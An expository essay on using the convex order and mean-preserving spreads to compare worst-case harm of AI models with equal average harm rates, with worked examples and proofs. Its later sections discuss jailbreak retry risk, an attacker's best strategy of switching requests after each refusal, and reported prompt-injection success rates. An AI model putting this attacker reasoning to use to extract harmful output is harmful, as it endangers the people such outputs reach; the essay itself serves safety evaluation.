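# Using the convex order to compare worst-case risk in AI models with equal average harm

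## Why an average harm rate does not fix the worst case

The convex order ranks probability distributions with the same mean by how spread out they are. Actuaries and economists use it to compare risks. For example, two insurance portfolios can cost the same on average while one has a much larger chance of a ruinous year. The convex order also applies to safety tests of AI models, where developers often summarise a model's behaviour in a single average. Two models can have the same average and still differ in how bad the worst of many uses is likely to be.

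### From single runs to an average

A safety evaluation uses a set of prompts, each of which is one test input or task. A run is one sampled response to a prompt or one attempt at a task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one run and give a harmful answer to it in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that an evaluation with one run per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Testers therefore need several runs of a prompt to know how a model handles it. With m prompts and n runs of each, the evaluation produces m × n responses.

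A judge, often another language model, then grades every response. Some judges, such as the one in the HarmBench benchmark, return only yes or no. Under its instructions, reprinted in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026), vague or very short responses do not count as harmful, but a response with warnings does if the harmful behaviour occurs alongside them. Other judges return a severity score for the run, here from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge with five grades: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They ran 313 harmful prompts 10,000 times each and counted a run as harmful when its score was at least 0.75. That cut-off reduces severity to a yes or no, so a 0.75 and a 1 count the same.

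The last step is to average the judge's verdicts over all prompts, which gives the harm rate, μ, the share of runs judged harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports the complement, a "harmless response rate", for prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic's consumer product adds, Fable 5.1 reached 94.67%, a harm rate of 5.33%. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, reached 96.67% and 96.94%, with error margins of 0.15 and 0.21 percentage points. These ranges overlap, so the two earlier models are hard to tell apart on this measure.

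An average harm rate doesn't measure how severe the failures were. Anthropic graded conservatively, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use while giving some procedural detail. Each one counts as much as a complete answer to the most dangerous request in the set.

The average harm rate also omits how failures are distributed across prompts. If a model is run 20 times on each of 100 prompts and the judge calls 100 of the 2,000 runs harmful, the harm rate is 5%, whether every prompt failed once or five prompts failed every time and the other 95 never did. The two cases have quite different distributions of per-prompt failure probability (the chance that one run on a given prompt is harmful). What the convex order can detect depends on whether one compares these probabilities or the outcomes of single runs.

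### Why the number of uses matters

Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. OpenAI, for example, was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025 (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*), and in 2026 it said it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

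The simplest model of such a deployment treats its k uses as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every use is a draw from the same distribution and no draw affects another. If each use has probability p of a harmful result, the chance of at least one harmful result in k uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Angell and colleagues take a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Their footnote approximates this chance by k × p = 1, which is accurate only when k × p is small. An evaluation of a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss a behaviour this rare, yet it would occur on most days of the deployment.

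The average is enough when the harm consists of many small injuries that add up, because the expected total over k uses is k times the average harm per use, however the harm is distributed. But the average does not determine the worst harm in k uses, which matters when, as Jones and colleagues put it, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". In their running example, an attacker repeatedly tries to get instructions for making chlorine gas, and one success is enough, however many refusals come before it.

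Two models can have the same average severity but different worst cases. Imagined model A scores 0.25 in 4% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while imagined model B scores 1 in 1% of its runs and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.01. In a thousand independent runs of each, model A's worst score is almost certainly 0.25 and cannot be higher, while model B has about a 99.996% chance of at least one run of full severity.

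*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a shallow evaluation of real models with repeated sampling. Models that looked broadly alike in the shallow evaluation differed more in their failure probabilities when the testers repeated the prompts. This is weaker evidence than the imaginary pair might suggest, because a shallow test can be too small to register rare failures, in which case the models' true averages were never equal.

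### Spreading a distribution around a fixed mean

A mean-preserving spread moves probability away from the centre of a distribution without changing its mean. For example, a model's harm score might change from always being 0.5 to being 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is still 0.5, but the expected score of the worse of two independent runs rises to 0.75, because it equals 1 unless both runs score 0. The expected score of the better run falls to 0.25. In general, a mean-preserving spread can raise but never lower the expected maximum of k independent draws, and can lower but never raise the expected minimum.

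Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, defined a mean-preserving spread for discrete distributions as a change in the probabilities of four values, a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < a₄. Some probability moves from a₂ down to a₁ and some from a₃ up to a₄, in amounts that keep the mean fixed. On a five-grade severity scale, for example, suppose a tenth of the runs move from 0.25 to 0 and another tenth from 0.75 to 1. The first shift lowers the mean by 0.025, and the second raises it by the same amount.

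If Y is riskier than X, and Z is riskier than Y, then Z should be riskier than X. Two spreads in a row can produce a change that no single spread could, so Rothschild and Stiglitz defined "riskier" using sequences of spreads. Let F and G be the cumulative distribution functions of X and Y, which give the probability of a value at or below each point, and let T(y) be the area under G − F from 0 to y. Their test for whether a sequence of spreads leads from X to Y is that T(y) is never negative and T(1) = 0. If the test holds and the distributions have finitely many values, as a judge's grades do, finitely many spreads are enough. Other distributions need a limit of such sequences.

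The original construction of the sequence contained a mistake. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected it in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on the paper, without changing any of the paper's conclusions. Abe (2024) gave a more direct way to build the sequence for lotteries with finitely many prizes in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*.

### The convex order and its three descriptions

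A function φ is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The square x² is convex, and so is any penalty that grows ever faster as harm gets worse. For random variables X and Y with finite means, X is below Y in the convex order, in symbols X ≤cx Y, when

E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every convex function φ.

The convex order only relates distributions with equal means. Both φ(x) = x and φ(x) = −x are convex, so the definition requires both E[X] ≤ E[Y] and E[X] ≥ E[Y]. The order therefore compares only spread. A model with a lower harm rate may have better or worse extremes than another, but the convex order cannot rank the two if their means differ.

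Checking every convex function is impossible in practice, and fortunately unnecessary. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, lists an equivalent condition that uses only thresholds: X ≤cx Y exactly when the means are equal and

E[(X − t)₊] ≤ E[(Y − t)₊] for every threshold t.

Here (x − t)₊ is the excess of x over t, or zero if x is below t. Insurers call the expected excess the pure premium of a stop-loss contract, which covers the part of a loss above an agreed amount. The expected excess over a severity of 0.1 is 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006 for model A and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for model B. Over a severity of 0.25, it is zero for A and 0.0075 for B. The inequality holds at every other threshold too, so A ≤cx B.

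Checking the inequality at every threshold t is enough because convex functions can be built from hinges. The graph of (x − t)₊ is a hinge, flat up to t and then rising in a straight line. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) uses the fact that every convex function is, up to a straight line, a mixture of these hinges and their mirror images (t − x)₊. The mirror images need no separate check, since (t − x)₊ equals (x − t)₊ − x + t, and −x + t has the same expectation on both sides when the means are equal. So if the inequality holds for each hinge, it holds for any mixture of them.

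A more concrete description comes from a theorem of the mathematician Volker Strassen. X ≤cx Y holds exactly when one can construct X and Y together, each with its own distribution, so that

Y = X + ε, with E[ε | X] = 0.

Y is X plus noise that averages zero whatever the value of X. *On Strassen's Theorem for support functions* (2023) states the result in terms of martingales, the mathematical model of a fair game, and the joint construction is called a martingale coupling. In the coupling for models A and B, B scores 0 whenever A does. When A scores 0.25, B scores 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, which also averages 0.25. A scores 0.25 in 4% of runs, so B scores 1 in a quarter of those, or 1% of all runs, as required.

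The coupling describes only distributions, so it doesn't require model B to be a noisier copy of model A, or the two models to fail on the same prompts. The condition on the noise is stricter than a lack of correlation with X, a point that Rothschild and Stiglitz credit in a footnote to the econometrician Arthur Goldberger.

One direction of Strassen's theorem follows from Jensen's inequality. If Y is X plus noise that has mean zero at every value of X, then for any convex function φ, the average of φ(Y) at a given value of X is at least φ(X). Averaging over X gives E[φ(Y)] ≥ E[φ(X)]. It is harder to prove the converse, that if this inequality holds for every convex φ, then X and Y can be coupled so that Y is X plus such noise.

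*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (Côté and Wang, 2026) shows that two definitions of the convex order in standard textbooks, long thought to be equivalent, are not when a variable has no finite mean. Severity scores and probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their means are finite and the two definitions agree.

### Pairs that the order leaves unranked

The convex order is only partial, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of distributions with equal means. Let X take the values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 with equal probability, and let Y take 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have mean 0.3. The expected excess above a threshold of 0.2 is larger for X (0.133 against 0.1), but the expected excess above 0.4 is larger for Y (0.033 against 0), so neither X ≤cx Y nor Y ≤cx X holds. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that for any such pair, one risk-averse person would prefer the first distribution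 and another would prefer the second.

Two distributions with equal means can always be compared by variance, but variance does not measure the worst case. Since squaring is convex, X ≤cx Y implies that Y has at least the variance of X, but the converse fails. In the example just given, both variances are 0.02, although the largest possible value is 0.4 for X and 0.5 for Y.

### Where the idea came from

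G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya studied an earlier form of the comparison, called majorization, which applies to lists of numbers. One list majorizes another of the same length if, for every k, its k largest entries sum to at least as much as the other's, and the two lists have the same total. For every convex function φ, the sum of φ over the entries is then at least as large for the majorizing list. In *Some Extensions of a Theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Polya*, Chong (1974) describes and extends their version for functions on an interval. If every entry of a list is equally likely, majorization and the convex order are the same relation.

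In 1970, five years after Strassen's theorem, Rothschild and Stiglitz brought the comparison to the economics of risk by asking when one random variable, Y, is "more variable" than another, X. They considered four answers: Y is X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has the greater variance. They proved that the first three are equivalent, but variance gives a different ordering. Their proof covers distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, which is also the range of a severity score.

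Economists more often call this idea second-order stochastic dominance, which is the same comparison for gains instead of losses. A gain X dominates a gain Y when expected utility is at least as high for X as for Y under every increasing concave utility function. Changing the sign turns gains into losses and concave functions into convex ones, which gives the increasing convex order. That order uses only increasing convex functions, so the means can differ. With equal means, both comparisons reduce to the convex order, which, as *Max-Plus decomposition of supermartingales and convex order* (2008) notes, does not depend on whether the variable is a gain or a loss. The word "dominates" can still mislead, because in second-order stochastic dominance the less spread distribution dominates, whereas Côté and Wang, like many writers on the convex order, say that Y dominates X when Y is more spread.

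## What the convex order says about the worst of k independent outcomes

If the imagined models A and B fail twice as often as before, A scores 0.25 with probability 0.08, B scores 1 with probability 0.02, and each otherwise scores 0. Both have a mean severity of 0.02, and B's scores are still a mean-preserving spread of A's. Over 50 independent runs, the expected worst score is about 0.246 for A and 0.636 for B.

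The gap goes in that direction because a spread never lowers the expected maximum of k independent draws and never raises the expected minimum. The proof uses the fact that an expected maximum is a weighted average of quantiles. The draws here are severity scores of single runs, but the result holds for any quantity with a finite mean.

### The expected maximum as an average over quantiles

The quantile function F⁻¹(u) is the smallest score x such that at least a share u of runs score x or lower. For model A, it is 0 when u ≤ 0.92 and 0.25 when u > 0.92. For model B, it is 0 when u ≤ 0.98 and 1 when u > 0.98.

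One can simulate a run by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and reading off F⁻¹(U), which has exactly the distribution F. Now simulate k runs in this way. Because F⁻¹ never decreases, the largest of the k uniform numbers yields the highest score. All k numbers fall below u with probability uᵏ, so the largest has density k uᵏ⁻¹. Averaging F⁻¹ over that density gives

E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)] = ∫₀¹ k uᵏ⁻¹ F⁻¹(u) du.

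*On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges* (Papadatos, 2016) uses this formula, divided by k, to determine which sequences of numbers can be the expected maxima of some distribution. When k = 1, the weight is 1 everywhere and the integral is the mean. As k grows, the weight shifts towards the worst outcomes, and at k = 50 about 99.5% of it lies on the worst tenth of the distribution.

For model A, the integral is 0.25 times the weight above 0.92, or 0.25 × (1 − 0.92ᵏ). For model B, it is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. Setting k = 50 gives the two figures above.

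### Why a spread cannot lower the expected maximum

Let H(s) be the integral of the quantile function from s up to 1:

H(s) = ∫ₛ¹ F⁻¹(u) du.

This upper integral is the part of the mean that comes from the worst fraction 1 − s of runs. Dividing it by 1 − s gives the average score of those runs, the tail average, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. X ≤cx Y holds exactly when X and Y have the same mean, which is H at s = 0, and H is at least as large for Y as for X at every s. Guéant states the same criterion with lower integrals, and notes that ordering the tail averages at every level, without requiring equal means, gives the increasing convex order.

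The criterion is the threshold test of the previous section in another form. For any threshold t,

E[(X − t)₊] = the maximum over s of H(s) − t(1 − s),

because the best place to start the integral is the level at which scores begin to exceed t. In the other direction,

H(s) = the minimum over t of E[(X − t)₊] + t(1 − s).

If Y's expected excess is at least as large at every t, then the expression to minimise is also at least as large at every t, and so is its minimum. The first formula gives the converse by the same reasoning. Gushchin and Borzykh (2017) prove the equivalence in *Integrated quantile functions* through this kind of pairing, known in convex analysis as duality.

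What remains is to connect H with the weight k uᵏ⁻¹. For k ≥ 2 this weight climbs from 0 to k, so one can build it by stacking thin steps, each of them zero below some level s and constant above it. The step that starts at s has height k(k − 1)sᵏ⁻² ds. Integrating the quantile function against a single step gives that height times H(s), and adding up the steps gives

E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)] = ∫₀¹ k(k − 1) sᵏ⁻² H(s) ds.

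The factor in front of H(s) is never negative, so if Y has the larger H at every level, it also has the larger expected maximum. This completes the proof. The inequality is strict for every k ≥ 2 unless X and Y have the same distribution, because two different distributions must differ in H over some interval.

*On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR* (Sun and Yao, 2017) proves the same formula in finance terms, where MAXVAR means the expected maximum of k independent copies of a loss. It writes MAXVAR as a weighted average of the tail averages, with weight k(k − 1)(1 − s)sᵏ⁻² on the average of the tail above level s. When k is large, most of the weight is on tails that hold very little probability.

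The argument works for any average whose weight rises with u, so it covers more than maxima. Such averages include the distortion risk measures with concave distortion, which *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists among the measures that never fall under a mean-preserving spread. A single quantile is not one of these measures, because all its weight is at one point. The 95th percentile of severity is 0.25 for model A and 0 for model B, so model B looks safer by that measure even though its severity is more spread out.

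Strassen's coupling gives a shorter proof. It lets us build k independent pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) in which each Yᵢ is Xᵢ plus noise that averages zero given Xᵢ. The maximum is a convex function of the k scores, so by Jensen's inequality adding the noise cannot lower its average. This argument requires the pairs to be independent of one another, so runs that share a cause need separate treatment.

### The expected minimum moves the other way

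The lowest of k uniform numbers exceeds u with probability (1 − u)ᵏ, so its density is k(1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹, and

E[min(X₁, …, Xₖ)] = ∫₀¹ k(1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹ F⁻¹(u) du.

This weight falls as u rises, so it can be built from steps that are constant up to a level s and zero beyond it. Each step gives a multiple of the quantile function's integral from 0 to s, which equals the mean minus H(s). When the means are equal, a larger H for Y makes this integral smaller, so a spread cannot raise the expected minimum. For two runs, the expected lower score is 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0016 for model A and 0.02² = 0.0004 for model B.

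When two models have the same average harm, the one with more spread has a worse worst run and a better best run on average. It is a common mistake to say that spread makes both the maximum and the minimum larger. With two draws, the expected higher score and the expected lower score add up to twice the mean, so one can rise only if the other falls. The best run matters if, for example, a developer samples several responses to a prompt and releases only the least harmful. With a perfect judge choosing between two responses, the average severity of what users see would be four times as high for A as for B.

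Both the expected maximum and the expected minimum rise when one distribution lies higher than another, which may be the source of the mistake. When the means differ and X is below Y in the increasing convex order, the expected maximum is at least as high under Y, but the expected minimum can be higher or lower. Suppose X is always 0.5. If Y is always 0.6, the expected minimum of two draws rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If Y is instead 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, the expected minimum falls to 0.36. In both cases X is below Y in the increasing convex order, and the expected maximum rises.

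### Equal mean severity is not an equal failure rate

The expected worst score separates the two models only gradually as the number of runs grows:

| Independent runs, k | Expected worst score, A | Expected worst score, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0384 | 0.0396 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.183 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 0.246 | 0.636 | 0.390 |
| 200 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.732 |

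Model A does some harm (a score above 0) in 8% of runs and model B in 2%, so the chance of at least one harmful run in 50 is 98.5% for A and 63.6% for B. B still has the higher expected worst harm, because A's worst run can never score more than 0.25.

The models therefore have equal mean severity but different failure rates. At the threshold Angell and colleagues used, which counts only scores of at least 0.75 as harmful, the rates still differ, with A's at zero and B's at 2%. Because the yes-or-no outcomes have different means under either cut-off, the convex order cannot rank them. An evaluator can use the result only if the models have the same mean for the quantity whose worst case is being compared.

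Model B, which scores 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, has the most spread distribution possible on a scale from 0 to 1 with mean 0.02. A convex function φ lies on or below its chord, so φ(x) ≤ (1 − x)φ(0) + xφ(1). Averaging over x shows that the expectation of φ is at most 0.98φ(0) + 0.02φ(1), which is its value for Model B. The least spread distribution is a score of 0.02 in every run. The convex order places every other severity distribution with this mean between the two. With a mean severity of 0.02, the expected worst of 50 runs can therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.636.

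### From the extremes to every rank

The scores of n runs, sorted from lowest to highest, are called order statistics. They are written X₁:ₙ, X₂:ₙ, …, Xₙ:ₙ and run from the minimum, X₁:ₙ, to the maximum, Xₙ:ₙ. The expectations of these n values form a vector called the expected order statistics.

One list majorizes another with the same total if, for every m, the sum of its m largest entries is at least as large as the other's. *Stochastic Orders and Majorization of Mean Order Statistics* (de la Cal and Cárcamo, 2006) proves that X ≤cx Y exactly when, for every sample size n, the expected order statistics of Y majorize those of X.

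Three runs are enough to see the pattern in models A and B.

| | Highest of 3 | Middle | Lowest | Sum of the two highest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.055328 | 0.004544 | 0.000128 | 0.059872 | 0.06 |
| Model B | 0.058808 | 0.001184 | 0.000008 | 0.059992 | 0.06 |

In expectation, B's highest score and the sum of its two highest scores are both larger, the totals are equal, and B's middle score is lower. Majorization allows this because it constrains the running sums, so individual entries in the middle of the list can be higher or lower.

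The results for the expected maximum and minimum are special cases of these inequalities. The inequality for the largest entry compares the expected maximums. The last inequality before the total compares the expected minimums, because the sum of all entries but the smallest is the fixed total minus the expected minimum. The inequalities in between compare the combined severity of the worst few runs, which may be the more useful quantity if a deployment can absorb one bad incident but not several. In 50 runs, the worst five have an expected total severity of 0.905 for A and 0.9995 for B, out of an expected total of 1 over all 50 runs for either model.

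One half of the proof repeats the argument for the maximum. A run at level u is among the j worst of n if at least n − j of the other n − 1 runs fall below u. The expected sum of the j highest scores is therefore a weighted integral of quantiles, where the weight at u is n times the probability that this happens. That probability rises with u, so a spread cannot lower the sum. When j = 1, the weight is n uⁿ⁻¹, as it was for the maximum.

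For the other half, suppose the means are equal but X ≤cx Y fails. Then H is larger for X than for Y at some level, say 0.9. In a very large sample, the worst tenth of the runs are almost exactly the runs above level 0.9, and their expected sum divided by n approaches H(0.9). So once n is large enough, this expected sum is larger for X. A failure of the order therefore breaks majorization of the expected order statistics at every sufficiently large sample size, which means that majorization at infinitely many sample sizes guarantees the order. The whole vector of expected order statistics is needed, because Y can have the larger expected maximum for every k ≥ 2 without being above X in the convex order.

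Barlow and Proschan (1966) and Alzaid and Proschan (1992) had proved the same majorization under stronger assumptions. Alzaid and Proschan, for example, required any two quantiles of Y to be at least as far apart as the same two quantiles of X. The later theorem covers models A and B even though they don't meet that condition: A's 90th and 95th percentiles are 0.25 apart, while B's are both 0.

The comparison also holds if the damage from an incident grows faster than its severity score, so that damage is g(X) for some increasing convex function g. De la Cal and Cárcamo show that the running sums keep their order when g(X) replaces X, although the totals may then differ. If damage is the square of severity, the expected worst damage in 50 runs is about 0.062 for A and still 0.636 for B, so the ratio between the models rises from 2.6 to about 10.

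The number of uses can also be random. *Preservation of stochastic orders for random minima and maxima, with applications* (2004) shows that the increasing convex order carries over to the maximum of a random number of draws, and the increasing concave order to the minimum. Suppose the number of uses in a day has the same distribution for both models and does not depend on how harmful the uses are. Then the inequality between the expected maxima holds for each possible number of uses, and therefore on average.

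### Two draws and the Gini mean difference

When k = 2, the expected maximum depends on just two features of a distribution: its mean and the average distance between two independent draws. That distance, E|X − X′|, is the Gini mean difference, after the statistician Corrado Gini. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. As Mohammed (2026), in *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?*, spells out, taking expectations gives

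E[max(X, X′)] = μ + ½ E|X − X′| and E[min(X, X′)] = μ − ½ E|X − X′|,

where μ is here the mean severity. Between two models with equal means, the gap in the expected worse of two runs is thus half the difference of their Gini mean differences, and the gap in the expected better run has the same size and the opposite sign. Model A's Gini mean difference is 0.0368 and model B's is 0.0392. Half the difference is 0.0012, as in the table for k = 2.

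In *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016) define the "maxiance", named by analogy with the variance, as the expected maximum of two draws minus the mean. In the standard theory of choice under risk, the amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is proportional to its variance. They show that in Menahem Yaari's alternative theory, in which people distort probabilities instead of payoffs, this amount is proportional to the maxiance. They also define the corresponding quantity for the minimum, which they consider perhaps the more natural measure of risk. Their outcomes are gains, so the worse draw is the lower one, whereas for harm scores it is the higher one.

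Variance can separate two models much more strongly than maxiance does. B's standard deviation is about twice A's (0.14 versus 0.068), but its expected worse score over two runs is only 3% higher. Variance gives rare large scores a heavy weight because it squares deviations from the mean, whereas two runs will seldom include such a score. Comparing pairs of runs would therefore hardly distinguish these models, even though their expected worst scores over 50 runs are far apart.

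### How the expected extremes change with k

For any distribution with a finite mean, the expected maximum never falls as k grows, and each further draw adds no more than the one before. The expected minimum never rises, and its steps shrink too. Watt (2022), in *Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size*, describes both facts as well known and derives them from formulas for the steps. For severity scores between 0 and 1, going from k to k + 1 draws raises the expected maximum by

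∫₀¹ F(x)ᵏ (1 − F(x)) dx.

The integrand is the chance that the first k draws all lie at or below x and the next one lies above it. As k grows, F(x)ᵏ shrinks because at least one of the earlier draws is more likely to have exceeded x.

In the example, going from k runs to k + 1 raises the expected worst score by 0.02 × 0.92ᵏ for model A and 0.02 × 0.98ᵏ for model B. Each added run contributes 8% less than the previous one for A and 2% less for B. Model A reaches 90% of its ceiling of 0.25 after 28 runs, and model B reaches 90% of its ceiling of 1 after 114. While k is small, both models' expected worst scores stay close to k times the mean and are hard to tell apart.

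Papadatos shows that as k grows, the ratio of the expected maximum to k tends to zero for every distribution with a finite mean, even one with no upper limit. Severity scores have an upper limit, so their expected maximum approaches the highest score the model can produce, and their expected minimum approaches the lowest.

The gap in expected worst score between two models need not keep widening with more runs either. In the example it approaches 0.75, the difference between the two models' maximum scores, but in other cases it shrinks. Suppose one model scores 1 with probability 0.1, 0.5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while a second scores 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Both have mean 0.2, and the second's scores are a spread of the first's. The gap is 0.01 at two runs, peaks at about 0.08 around ten runs, and falls below 0.003 by fifty, when both models have almost certainly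 had a run that scores 1.

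## Choosing the quantity to compare: outcomes, severity or failure probability per prompt

Many safety evaluations record only whether each run was harmful, and the convex order cannot distinguish models with equal harm rates from such records. If a harmful run scores 1 and a harmless run scores 0, the expectation of any function φ of the score is (1 − μ)φ(0) + μφ(1), where μ is the harm rate. This depends on the model only through μ, so two models with equal harm rates have identical outcome distributions. Over k independent uses, each on a fresh prompt, both models have a 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ chance of at least one harmful run.

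The comparison becomes informative when the quantity can take more than two values. Severity scores can, as in the previous section's imagined models. The number of harmful runs in a batch and the per-prompt failure probability P can too, and both can reflect how a model's failures are distributed across prompts.

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 simulated banking tasks that involved a conversation with a bank employee. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 each completed the task in 73 of 200 attempts, so the two models have the same distribution of individual outcomes. A difference appears only when the attempts are grouped by task. Gemini failed all eight attempts on six tasks, while Grok did so on three.

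### The failure probability of a prompt

P is the failure probability of a randomly drawn prompt. Jones and colleagues call P the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it the query-risk. The average of P over prompts is the harm rate, E[P] = μ.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example in terms of success. An agent gets one task 75% of the time and completes it with probability 0.2. It gets another task 25% of the time and completes it with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A second agent that completed each task with probability 0.35 would have the same success rate with no spread, so the first agent's distribution of success probabilities is a mean-preserving spread of the second's.

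Changing the mix of tasks changes the distribution of P even if the model stays the same. Comparing P between two models therefore requires testing both on the same prompts, in the same proportions. It also requires the same judge, because P is the probability that the judge labels a response harmful.

The spread of P describes how failure probability varies between prompts, not an evaluator's uncertainty about one fixed probability. The convex order also applies to that uncertainty. For example, *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments* (2019) uses the order to compare two random variables that have the same mean and are both meant to estimate a single probability of failure.

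### Four worst cases and their directions

Suppose that runs on the same prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed. The "worst case" over k uses could then mean any of the following:

- Fresh-prompt risk is the chance of at least one harmful run when each of the k runs has its own randomly drawn prompt: 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ.
- Retry risk is the chance of at least one harmful run when all k runs use the same randomly drawn prompt: 1 − E[(1 − P)ᵏ].
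- Recurrence risk is the chance that all k runs on one randomly drawn prompt are harmful: E[Pᵏ].
- Worst-prompt risk is the expected highest failure probability among k randomly drawn prompts: E[max(P₁, …, Pₖ)].

Jones and colleagues define fresh-prompt risk and worst-prompt risk for a given set of queries, under the names "aggregate risk" and "worst-query risk".

Replacing P with a mean-preserving spread of P leaves fresh-prompt risk unchanged, because that risk depends only on μ. Retry risk falls or stays the same. The function (1 − p)ᵏ is convex between 0 and 1, so a spread cannot lower E[(1 − P)ᵏ], the chance that all k runs are harmless. Recurrence risk rises or stays the same, because pᵏ is also convex. Worst-prompt risk also rises or stays the same, by the previous section's result on expected maxima, with P in place of severity. When k is at least 2, retry, recurrence and worst-prompt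 risk all change unless the distribution of P stays the same.

With two runs, retry risk is 2μ − μ² − Var(P) and recurrence risk is μ² + Var(P). For a fixed μ, any increase in the variance of P raises recurrence risk and lowers retry risk by the same amount.

An extreme case shows how large the differences can be. From here on, model A and model B are a new imagined pair, both with a harm rate of 1%. Model A fails with probability 1% on every prompt. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Model C lies between them: it fails with probability 10% on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. With k = 100, the four quantities are:

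| | Model A | Model C | Model B | Effect of a spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-prompt risk | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.634 | none |
| Retry risk | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.01 | falls |
| Recurrence risk | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 0.01 | rises |
| Worst-prompt risk | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.634 | rises |

If the models are run once on each of a hundred different prompts, they are equally likely to cause harm at least once. If they are run a hundred times on one prompt, model A is 63 times as likely as model B to cause harm at least once, but it will practically never fail on every run. A set of a hundred prompts has a 63.4% chance of including at least one on which model B always fails, while model A's failure probability is no higher than 1% on any of them. Which model has the worse worst case therefore depends on what is being repeated.

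Spread also makes a model look more consistent. The chance that k runs on one prompt give mixed results, some harmful and some not, is retry risk minus recurrence risk, so spread can lower it but never raise it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this inequality for groups of runs in training. In the example, 100 runs per prompt give mixed results on 63.4% of prompts for model A and on none for model B. A tester who reran prompts to check for unstable behaviour would find none in B.

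### Many users or one attacker

Fresh-prompt risk is the relevant quantity for a provider whose users send varied requests, each only once. Two models with the same harm rate on those requests are equal on this measure, however their failures are distributed.

Retry risk is the risk from an attacker who keeps submitting the same request. Retrying helps against model A because every further attempt has the same 1% chance of success, but an attacker who fails once against model B gains nothing by trying again. In less extreme cases, a refusal is still evidence that the model rarely fails on that prompt, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

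*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a model with many problems to solve and a limited number of attempts. It proves that the model solves the most problems by moving to another problem after every failed attempt, whatever the distribution of difficulty. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer, to any of many requests, should likewise switch requests after each failure. The attacker's chance of success is then the fresh-prompt risk, which for a single model is never lower than the retry risk.

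Developers already report a version of retry risk for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a benchmark of 28 scenarios. For Opus 5, the probability was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Sol had the same 3.1% chance, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 37.6% of the time. The reported 20.0% is lower, as one would expect if some scenarios or attacks had much higher success rates than others.

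The same card shows a sharper contrast for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, with a safeguard checking for injected instructions. It succeeded in 0.43% of attempts against Opus 5 without extended thinking and 0.46% against Claude Mythos 5 with it (about 12 and 13 of 2,800 attempts). All the successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, while those against Mythos 5 came from three. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 0.43% would have produced at least one success in about eight of them. The attacker refined its attacks as it went, so the attempts were not independent, and a difference of two scenarios out of 14 is weak evidence that the models differ. The concentration of successes in so few scenarios is harder to attribute to chance than the difference between the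 models.

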